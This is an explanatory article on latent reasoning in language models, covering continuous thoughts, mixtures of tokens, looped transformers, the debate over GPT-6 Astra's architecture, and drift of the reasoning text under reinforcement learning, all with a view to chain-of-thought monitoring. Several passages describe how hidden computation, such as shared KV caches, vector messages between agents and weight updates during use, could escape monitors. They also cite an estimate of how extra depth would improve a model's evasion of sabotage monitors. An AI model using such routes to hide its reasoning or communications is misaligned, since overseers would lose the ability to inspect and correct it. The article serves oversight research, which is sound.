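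Zhu and colleagues proved that this takes at most as many steps as the longest distance between two points in the network. With written steps, the best known method for a transformer of fixed depth needs on the order of n² steps for n points. Nobody has shown that written steps can't do better, which the researchers list as an open problem. Their proof requires the vectors for all tokens to be perpendicular, which is possible only if each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma 3 1B's vocabulary has over 200 times as many tokens as each vector has numbers, so in a model like that the branches would start to interfere.

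The researchers then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps, where guessing gives 50%. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts and about 75% with a written chain of thought. A 12-layer model that wrote its steps solved 83%. The trained vectors looked much like those in the construction, with the current thought matching reachable points better than unreachable ones. But the model didn't weight the reachable points equally, and it seems to have searched broadly before narrowing in. By the fourth step, links on the correct route had an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable links overall.

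*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of why this happens without any instruction to search in parallel. In a simplified two-layer model, how strongly the model follows local links stays bounded during training, which keeps it from committing to one branch too early. These are good results, but they are limited to small models and graph puzzles. They don't establish whether large models search this way on ordinary problems, and the evidence from Soft Thinking, described below, is discouraging.

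### CODI and the colon before the answer

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's shortfall on GSM8K to its staged training. If the model learns one stage badly, or forgets it, every later stage builds on the mistake.

CODI drops the stages. The same model practises two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training connects the two tasks at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches that colon, its hidden states have taken in the written steps. Training pulls the student's hidden states at the same colon towards the teacher's, in every layer. The quantity it minimises is

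α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × average of |h_teacher − h_student| over the layers

where h is the hidden state at the colon and α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The last term changes only the student's side, so the teacher doesn't drift towards a student that can't yet solve anything.

The continuous thoughts have no training target of their own, so the student can fill them with anything that produces the right hidden state at the colon. Shen and colleagues also removed the last written step from the teacher's text. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little information about the reasoning.

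With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, almost matching the 44.1% for written reasoning. With the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%. CODI was 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the written steps were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the wider gap in the larger one is a reason not to assume that CODI would match the accuracy of written reasoning at the size of today's leading models.

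### Mixtures of words

Hidden states are also harder to reuse as inputs in larger models. Models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters typically use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, which keeps the final hidden state fairly close to a valid input. Larger models usually have two separate tables. According to *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), their hidden states therefore make poor inputs, and even extensive retraining may not fix the mismatch.

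Their method goes through the vocabulary instead. It uses the kind of token mixture that DeepMind and Redwood count differently, an average of the tokens' vectors weighted by their probabilities:

next input = Σ p_k × e_k

Here p_k is the probability of token k and e_k is its vector. If the model gives "therefore" 60% and "but" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "therefore" plus 0.4 times the vector for "but". This requires no training, but the model has never received such inputs and can start repeating itself, so the software ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row.

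Zhang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on four mathematics and science benchmarks. With the mixtures, its average score rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its reasoning became 11.6% shorter. They concluded that the mixtures let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same code and got the opposite result. Across eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 82.4% with ordinary sampling and 80.1% with Soft Thinking. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 78.5% to 72.1%. They describe a version without the early stopping rule, which might account for some of the disagreement.

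Wu and colleagues' analysis of what happens inside the model is more informative than either set of scores. At nearly a million reasoning steps, they compared the model's next prediction after three inputs: the full mixture, its most likely token alone, and its second most likely token alone. The mixture usually led to nearly the same prediction as the top token. The second token often led to a completely different prediction, so including it in the mixture had hardly affected the result.

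The researchers also built mixtures by hand, with 60% of one token and 40% of another, and followed them through the model's layers. Traces of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, but after that the 60% token's continuation grew stronger and the other faded. The model behaved much as if it always picked its most likely token, which tends to produce repetitive text.

Their remedy was to add randomness. Before mixing, the software adds a random number g_i to the logarithm of each token's probability π_i, and then computes new weights:

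y_i = exp((g_i + log π_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp((g_k + log π_k)/τ)

Now a less likely token sometimes gets the largest weight. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. With this change, Soft Thinking did better than ordinary sampling overall, though the gain came more from varying the dominant token than from following several tokens at once.

These findings are consistent with the results on graph puzzles. A mixture contains more information than a single token, but a model has to learn to use it. Zhu and colleagues trained their small model on its own vectors, whereas QwQ-32B had only received one token at a time.

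### Sixty-four symbols without meanings

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) still used tokens, but ones with no ordinary meaning. They added 64 new symbols to existing models and had the models write up to 128 of them before each answer. Each symbol conveys at most 6 bits, so a full sequence conveys at most 768 bits, about as much as 46 ordinary tokens from the vocabulary of Wang and colleagues.

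The symbols start as random vectors, so the model has to learn how to use them. In the first phase of training, it sees a question, a written solution, a string of random symbols and the answer. An attention mask lets the symbols use the written solution but blocks the answer from using it directly, so anything useful in the solution must reach the answer through the hidden states at the symbols' positions. In the second phase, the model no longer sees the written solution and learns to produce the symbols from the question alone. The researchers repeated both phases three times, then used reinforcement learning to favour symbol sequences that led to good answers.

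Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, scored 90.8% this way on the competition problems in MATH-500, using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. With written reasoning and reinforcement learning, the same model scored 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. With blank pause tokens, it scored only 78.6%.

On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the scores were again close, at 24.4% with symbols and 25.6% with words. But the model with symbols still generated 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be symbols. The rest must have been ordinary text in the response, where the model could reason in words. The result therefore doesn't show that 128 symbols can replace long reasoning on hard problems.

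When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly what the model had scored before any of this training. Reinforcement learning made the model use a few symbols very often and others rarely, much as people use words, so the average symbol conveyed less than 6 bits.

Each symbol can carry much less information than a vector of thousands of numbers, so the method's success probably depends on the computation at each symbol's position. The answer can attend to the hidden states there through the KV cache. The symbols also depended on written reasoning, at least early in training. When the researchers skipped the first two phases and used only reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.0%, slightly below its starting score.

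### Reinforcement learning on continuous thoughts

Reinforcement learning works on symbols, as it does on words, because the model makes a choice at every step. The model generates several chains of reasoning for each question, and training makes the choices in the chains with better results more likely. A plain continuous thought involves no choice, so the same question always leads to the same vectors and there are no alternatives to compare.

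*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding the same kind of randomness that Wu and colleagues used, then applying reinforcement learning directly to the continuous representations. It reports better results than earlier methods for either words or vectors. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adapts reinforcement learning to mixtures of words, but notes that mixtures are limited in what they can express, since each one lies between the vectors of existing tokens. A model may also degrade or repeat itself when it encounters an unfamiliar mixture.

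For less restricted vectors, *Latent-GRPO* (2026) identifies three causes of instability. Random noise can push a thought into a region the model can't interpret. The noise also creates a mismatch between the thoughts the model samples and the ones training optimises. If two lines of reasoning both lead to the right answer, training towards both can pull the vectors to a point between them that represents neither. The method ignores invalid samples, restricts the noise to one direction and selects a single correct path to guide the start of the reasoning. It gave stable improvements, with much shorter chains than reinforcement learning on written text.

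Even when training is stable, it is hard to judge a thought by the answer that follows it, because the model can make a mistake after a good thought or guess correctly after a useless one. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) proposes sampling several thoughts for each question, freezing each one, and having the model answer several times from it. The average reward for those answers estimates how useful the thought was.

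But higher scores don't prove that a model uses its thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that learned latent reasoning in stages and was then trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers interfered with its thoughts, for example by replacing them with zeros, they found no evidence that the model relied on their specific content, either before or after reinforcement learning. Removing the thoughts altogether reduced performance slightly. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mainly improved what was already in the model's weights.

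This result comes from one setting and doesn't refute the gains reported elsewhere. But it means researchers studying latent reasoning should test what happens when they scramble or replace the vectors. Otherwise, what looks like better hidden reasoning could be the effect of better weights or a few extra positions.

### A hidden state alongside every word

All the methods so far train an existing model to use a limited number of hidden steps. Building feedback into a model from pretraining makes training much slower, because it removes the main advantage of transformers during training. When a model learns from existing text, every token is available from the start, so the software can process thousands of positions at the same time. If each position also needs the final hidden state from the one before, the software has to process them in order. A text of 8,192 tokens then takes 8,192 passes,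 one after another, and the error signal has to travel back through all of them. Coconut has the same problem on a small scale, since n continuous thoughts require n + 1 passes.

Wang and colleagues found a way around most of this cost. Their full-bandwidth transformer still writes an ordinary token at every step, but it combines that token's vector with the previous hidden state before passing both to the bottom layer:

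next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the previous hidden state, e is the vector for the new token, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned numbers. The function σ squeezes each number on the token's side to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token determines how much of each number from the hidden state gets through. The researchers chose this asymmetrical design so that the model couldn't ignore the hidden state, although a small experiment gave no sign of that problem in a symmetrical design. The extra work adds less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token.

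In training, the model first processes all positions of a text in parallel, as usual. The software then shifts the resulting hidden states one position to the right, combines them with the tokens and runs the whole text through the model again, still in parallel. A third pass can use the hidden states from the second. Each extra pass carries information one position further, so three passes give the error signal a path across two feedback steps. The model learns to predict the next token on every pass.

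It was unclear whether a model trained on two or three passes would remain stable when its feedback ran for thousands of tokens. When 75% of batches were ordinary single-pass batches and 25% had two passes, the model's predictions got worse once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Replacing some of the two-pass batches so that 3% of all batches had three passes solved the problem. The error then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and the model remained stable in a test with 1,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough. They schedule the extra passes late in training, so most of the run is identical to that of a standard model.

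They trained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens, which they say is the largest pretraining run for a design of this kind. The table shows accuracy after further training to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
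| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | 67.9% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback on | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| The same, with a second pass over the prompt | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 41.7% |

The researchers estimated that the overall gain was about the same as from using 1.5 times as much training data. With extra passes over the prompt, the models predicted text and answered multiple-choice questions as well as standard models trained on twice the data. The version in the table needed 1.28 times the usual computation for its 400 billion tokens, so the saving is larger in data than in computation. Turning on the feedback clearly improved the GSM8K score, made little difference on the programming tasks and slightly lowered the MATH-500 score, which rose again with the second pass over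 the prompt.

The feedback also shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the hidden state did some of the reasoning previously done in words, but mainly in models without instruction training and without worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which standard models had written, taught the model to spell everything out again. Training on the model's own output might preserve the shorter style, but they haven't tested this.

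This design is more misleading than Coconut for someone monitoring the chain of thought. A second stream of information runs beside the text, which continues as normal, with no gap to show where hidden reasoning took place. By Redwood's approximation, one pass through this model has a depth of about 1,800. Since the hidden state never has to become a word, 1,000 tokens of feedback raise the opaque serial depth to about 1.8 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes monitoring harder and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly.

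### Memories and messages in vectors

A company that runs a chatbot can delete the KV cache when a user leaves and rebuild it later from the saved text. With latent feedback, an ordinary pass over the text doesn't restore the cache, because each token's cached values also depend on the hidden state before it. The company could still rebuild the cache by repeating the original process, but only one token at a time.

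Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the cache with a few parallel passes instead. They tested this on four answers to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens. Three passes recovered the stored vectors to within about 1.2%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Additional passes hardly improved these results.

A calculation about three times as deep as a normal pass therefore reproduced nearly everything that 420 steps of feedback had produced. In those four answers, the model apparently wasn't carrying long chains of hidden reasoning from start to finish, even though its design allows them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was small and had trained on at most three passes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for using more of its available depth.

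Other systems keep vectors to avoid rereading the text. Recurrent memory transformers, which date from 2022, split a long text into segments and pass a set of memory vectors from each segment to the next, as Hao and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. If a system saved and updated such vectors between conversations, it would have the black-box memory for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no limit on depth.

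AI agents can also send each other vectors instead of written messages. Hao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pham and colleagues that explored this in debates between models, and the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) lists more recent work on latent collaboration between agents. Two copies of the same model can use each other's hidden states fairly directly, but different models would need some kind of translation, for the same reason that a large model's final hidden state makes a poor input to its own bottom layer. A supervisor can now read what one agent asks another to do, but if the agents exchanged vectors, the supervisor would need a decoder that worked for every pair of agents.

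A model can also carry information forward in its weights if the software trains it slightly during use. This training stores what the model has just read or done as small changes across its parameters, with no separate memory or message to inspect. Even a complete transcript would not be enough to reconstruct the model's later hidden states unless someone had also saved the weights from that time.

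## Repeating layers before each word: looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. This gives the model more serial computation between words without the token-to-token vector feedback that Coconut uses. The idea dates from 2018, but few people outside the field had heard of it until press reports about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. How much it threatens monitoring depends on how many loops are worth running and on what information the loops for one token can read from the loops for another.

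### How Huginn loops

The reports compared Astra's design to Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, Huginn has eight layers. The first two process the token, the next four run in a loop, and the last two produce the probabilities for the next token.

At the start of each loop, the model joins the previous loop's hidden state to the output of the opening layers. A learned matrix shrinks the combined list of numbers back to the normal length, and the four middle layers process it. Every loop therefore has access to the original input, however much the hidden state has changed. A token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers with 32 loops and 260 with 64, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

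The loop lets results from later layers feed back into earlier ones. In the sum (36 + 59) × 4 − 17, if the model computes 95 late in one pass, that result can return to the first of the middle layers on the next pass. The same layers could then do the multiplication and, one pass later, the subtraction, though nobody has shown that Huginn divides its work this neatly. Biran and colleagues had to copy hidden states from later layers to earlier ones by hand, whereas a looped transformer does something similar on every token.

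During training, the software sets the number of loops at random, with an average of 32 and only rarely as many as 64. This prepares the model to give a usable result after different amounts of computation. Whoever runs the finished model can then choose, say, 8, 32 or 64 loops. The software can also set the number separately for each token, by comparing the next-token probabilities after each loop with those after the loop before and stopping when they hardly differ.

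Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, largely levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on GSM8K and the programming tasks in HumanEval benefited from more. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka summarises, suggests a reason. With the number of parameters fixed, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics. Extra loops therefore seem to add very little knowledge and mainly to add reasoning, which is what people monitor a model's text to find.

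### Extra loops or extra parameters

Later models loop much less. ByteDance's Ouro runs its layers four times, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its layers twice.

| Model | Parameters | Layers that repeat | Loops | Layers a token goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | all 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | all 22 | 2 | 44 |

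Ouro runs an eighth as many loops as Huginn but is still deeper, because each of its loops has twelve times as many layers. The number of loops alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can compute before it writes.

Ouro also has a learned gate that can take the answer from an earlier pass when a token needs less computation. But the released software runs all four passes first, so the gate saves no computation. Nanbeige's developers tried a third pass and found that it brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. They also got better results by training a looped model from scratch than by converting an ordinary model that had already been trained.

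Loopie, from July 2026, was the largest looped model in the published literature at the time. It has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, and uses two loops. Its developers say it overcomes a long-standing finding that, for the same amount of computation, more parameters beat more loops. This description comes from a literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* An AI model wrote the summary, and the essay's author had not read most of its sources. A commenter who had looked at the Loopie paper understood the gain as roughly 30% faster computation from better use of memory bandwidth, and said the developers had used that speedup to make the model bigger.

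The older finding makes sense given the resources a loop uses. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and as much space in the KV cache, because each pass produces its own keys and values. Looping saves memory only for the weights. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) isolates this trade-off by comparing models with one, two, four and eight loops in which every token goes through the same number of layers, counting repeats, so the computation per token stays level while the number of distinct parameters falls by a factor of up to 3.2.

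*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice is equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many parameters. A looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would then perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Adding a second block with its own weights would double the parameters, so on this estimate a repeat provides a bit more than a third of the benefit of a new block and takes nearly as much computation. Looping therefore makes sense for a company short of memory, but not for one short of computing power.

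SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka also covers, tried to compare looped and ordinary models with equal computation, parameter counts and KV cache sizes. Its looped mixture-of-experts models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the hidden state narrower. They then added experts to restore the number of parameters and adjusted the attention to keep the KV cache about the same size. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, even though it saved no memory.

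SMELT's main analysis keeps the number of passes at two, so it doesn't show whether a tenth would help. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) varies the number and fits a law in which the benefit of looping has an upper limit that depends on how sparse the model is. Two earlier laws, for models without experts, have no such limit.

Stability is a further obstacle. According to the AI-written literature summary, one group found that plain looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version could train with up to 12, but its performance became unpredictable when it ran for more loops than in training. Huginn does extend to 64, so the limit depends on the design. *Parcae* (2026), which also aims at stable training, reports that the more loops a model has on average in training, the more loops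 it needs afterwards to reach the same quality. These results come from small models, and the published experiments stop far short of frontier scale. The largest companies may know whether the results hold there.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

On September 1, 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. A person with knowledge of Astra's development had told the publication that the model used recurrent depth, and that models built this way would reveal less of their thinking. The story added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned that developers might take the technique further. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from later that month,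 quotes the story's central passages.

Some later coverage left out these qualifications. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) contrasted Astra with models that write their reasoning in English. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026) correctly explained that a looped transformer writes nothing between loops, but concluded that "the only natural language output of the model is the final answer".

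That conclusion is wrong. After the last loop, the model writes a token, both in its chain of thought and in its answer. Huginn and Astra can reason in text like any other language model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes examples of Astra's chains of thought next to those of earlier models. Kahn also put the reduction in computing power at 50% to 90%, far above what SMELT found when it held other resource use equal.

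Jakub Pachocki replied on social media about four hours after the original story, saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes.

The statement neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the same post. Raschka considers a looped design highly likely but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops, which assumes that a single pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

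The reply changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the news very bad if true, but then wrote that the increase in depth seemed minor. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, wrote that the day a leading company trained a recurrent model at frontier scale would be among the darkest of the current era, but that "this day is not today". Pachocki also co-wrote the position paper, which cites the work on Huginn.

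### More layers or a dial

Raschka was skeptical from the start, because reusing layers in a loop adds computation before the next token just as adding new layers would. A model with more loops may write shorter chains of thought, but so does a bigger model. At similar performance, GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol that much less interpretable as a result. Better models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, as a well-prepared student needs less scratch paper in an exam.

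This is hard to fault as an account of a single model. A model with 32 layers that loops twice has no more serial steps than one with 64 layers, and there is no obvious reason it would be harder to monitor. It might even be slightly easier, since the second pass has to use the same weights as the first. But the comparison with Luna and Sol is reassuring only if it is harmless for the larger model to write out less of its reasoning. A monitor has less to read whether the missing steps took place in new layers or repeated ones.

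Critics were more worried that looping would make it easy to increase depth later. An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, and making it deeper means training another, slower one. A looped model's depth may be adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, praised Pachocki's openness about depth but pointed out that the statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could trivially turn up. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run Astra with many more loops after little or no extra training, whether Astra's ability to reason without text had jumped above trend, and whether the new design made a large increase in depth the natural next step. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, made a similar point about the option to "massively increase the recurrence".

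Research on small models is mixed on whether developers can change the loop count after training. Huginn shows that they can train a model mostly at moderate loop counts and run it at higher ones. But its developers prepared it for this by varying the count during training, and some other looped models became unreliable outside the range they had trained on. The result from *Parcae* also counts against the suspicion that OpenAI trained Astra with many loops and restricted it to a few for release, because a model trained that way would probably lose quality at the low setting. A little more training might fix that, though, which is why Greenblatt asked about that possibility.

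It is also unclear how many loops a model would need to become much better at evading monitors. Joey Yudelson estimated from the no-CoT time horizons that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to carry out sabotage unnoticed. Repeated layers probably add less than new ones, so the same effect might take more than eight loops. Models with that many loops exist only at small scale, and current evidence on cost favours two to four.

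Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. If one leading company adopts the technique and succeeds, others may follow and push it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Hashim links such reactions to some people's view that no company should give up even a little monitorability for performance, because a norm against doing so is easier to defend than a limit at a particular depth.

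This worry depends on deeper looping being worth the cost, not on Astra being hard to monitor, so Raschka's argument doesn't address it. If the benefit levels off after a few passes, companies will stop there even without a norm. If someone finds a way to make dozens of loops worth the cost at frontier scale, a company that wanted to stay at two would be at a disadvantage.

### When loops share a cache

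Limiting the number of loops per token limits the hidden computation of the whole response only if late loops can't pass their results to early loops of later tokens. Whether they can depends on how the model stores its KV cache.

Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and keeps a separate cache for each loop. In each loop, a new token can read what earlier tokens stored in that same loop. As in an ordinary transformer, information moves sideways or up, never down. The longest hidden path is therefore ten loops, however long the response is.

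Ten caches take up a lot of memory, so Huginn can let loops share a smaller number. With five caches for ten loops, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. The next token's first loop then reads the previous token's loop 6 results from cache 1. Five loops later, the token's own loop 6 results, which build on those, replace them in cache 1, and the following token's first loop reads them. Each token adds five loops to this path of computation, so after 1,000 tokens the path is about 5,000 loops long, although no token has gone through more than ten. Huginn's developers noted that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

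None of this would have to appear in the text. The model would keep writing tokens, which might be a sensible chain of thought or filler, while a separate calculation continued in the cache. This would be an exception to Korbak and colleagues' argument that a transformer can return results to its lower layers only by writing them down.

Sharing a cache can let a model carry long calculations across tokens, but the model doesn't necessarily use it that way. Huginn's operators can switch on cache sharing in the finished model, so training probably did little to teach it to do this. A company that trained with a shared cache from the beginning could get a different result. Sharing can also make a model worse. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate caches. According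 to a remark quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, models that vary the number of loops from token to token usually have to give up separate caches, and the result is unreliable and seldom worth it.

Whether Astra could have a shared cache of this kind depends on what Pachocki meant by the computation graph. His figure rules one out if it covers everything the model computes between readable states over a whole response, but not if it covers only one token at a time. Other statements from OpenAI staff suggest the first reading. Korbak denied that frontier-scale recurrent models had arrived, and Micah Carroll, who also works at OpenAI, said it was false that the company was using neuralese. These statements would be badly misleading if Astra's hidden reasoning could continue from token to token without limit. Some people still suspect that it can because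 Astra improved greatly at answering without written reasoning, but extra depth within each token or better training could produce the same improvement. OpenAI could resolve the question by stating which loops can read which caches, without revealing much about the rest of the design.

### Competing explanations for the drop in monitorability

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it tends to write shorter and less informative chains of thought. OpenAI's researchers don't think looping is the cause, though it would be a plausible one, since a model that can do more between words has less need to write. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports that Korbak attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than to architectural changes.

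OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card itself. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. This doesn't rule out the architecture as a cause of the shorter chains, because a model can write little without being asked to. OpenAI has a good argument on controllability, which rose in Astra over the course of reinforcement learning, since a model's architecture doesn't change during that training. Depth might still make such a skill easier to learn.

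Five days after the first news story, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave three reasons for the wider decline. First, reasoning models now mix their thinking with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between supervised output and unsupervised thought. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

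*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that growing capability explains much of the decline, but argues that it is too big to be a continuation of earlier trends and that nobody seems to have predicted it. OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, but in Astra, reinforcement learning increased controllability. The commentary lists several possible causes besides looping. For example, developers may have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as Anthropic did with some of its models, or the training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought.

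The explanations overlap more than they seem to in the debate. Pachocki's third reason is that models can do more without words, and added depth would have that effect. If the rough relation between layers and no-CoT time horizons also held for repeated layers, doubling the depth could account for much of Astra's jump. The increase in depth could therefore be small enough to satisfy Pachocki's statement and still matter.

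A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without loops and compare their chains of thought at equal ability. SMELT made this comparison for prediction accuracy but not for monitorability. If loops caused much of the decline in monitorability, a company could remove them and accept a somewhat worse or more expensive model. If the decline comes from intelligence in general, the company has no comparable part to remove, which is why *Astra is hard to monitor* calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case.

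### What is public about current designs

Kahn reported Pachocki's promise that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later. *An Alien Mind* discusses monitoring at length but doesn't describe the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on November 17. Pachocki's factor of two described the frontier models OpenAI had at the start of September, so it doesn't establish the depth of the GPT-6.2 models. If Astra does have a dial, each new version needs a new figure. Redwood Research asks for such figures at regular intervals, with outside verification, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

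Outsiders have also speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a looped transformer. They wrote OpenMythos, a program listed on Ecosyste.ms that tries to reconstruct the model with opening layers, a looped block and closing layers, much like Huginn. Its creators say they relied only on public research and speculation and have no connection to Anthropic, so the program isn't evidence of how Anthropic built Mythos. Google has published the design of its open Gemma 3 models, in which a token goes through each layer once, but that doesn't reveal how Google builds Gemini, its strongest model.

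## Written reasoning that changes under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a model's written reasoning even if its architecture stays the same. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. This training acts directly on the reasoning text, and little in it keeps the text readable. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) named drift from legible English as one of four threats to monitoring, along with direct pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure, and the move to latent reasoning.

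### What the reward leaves free

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first training it on examples of human reasoning. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Software checked the final answer, or ran tests if the answer was a program. It also checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the right places, but it did not evaluate the content of the reasoning.

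Training then compares each solution's reward, r_i, with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training applies the same A_i to every token in a solution, making tokens in right solutions more likely and those in wrong ones less likely. If a right solution contains a pointless digression or a word used in an odd sense, those become more likely too.

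Most of these accidents should cancel out, because a word that has no effect on the answer will turn up about as often in wrong solutions as in right ones. But they cancel only on average, and when chance favors one wording, the reward does not reverse the change. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of noise as one way the language could slowly drift. Training more consistently favors wording that helps even slightly, whether or not people can follow it.

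### What holds the text near human language

The strongest restraint is probably the model's starting point, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model has already written. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. If the starting model would use some private code less than once in a billion solutions, the code would almost certainly never appear, so training could not reward it. The model could still reach such a code through many small changes, if each one made the next more likely.

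The vocabulary also limits what training can change. Training can adjust a continuous thought slightly, but for a token it can only change how likely the model is to write it and what the model does after reading it. Tokens can take on new meanings this way, though probably more slowly than vectors.

Many developers add a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's version is

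penalty = β × (q − log q − 1)

where q is the probability of a solution under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. If the two models agree, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. DeepSeek set β to 0.001. Even if the model became 1,000 times as likely as the reference to write a certain solution, the penalty would be only about 0.006, which is tiny next to an A_i of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model down a little, but it didn't limit how far the model could move from its starting point over the whole run.

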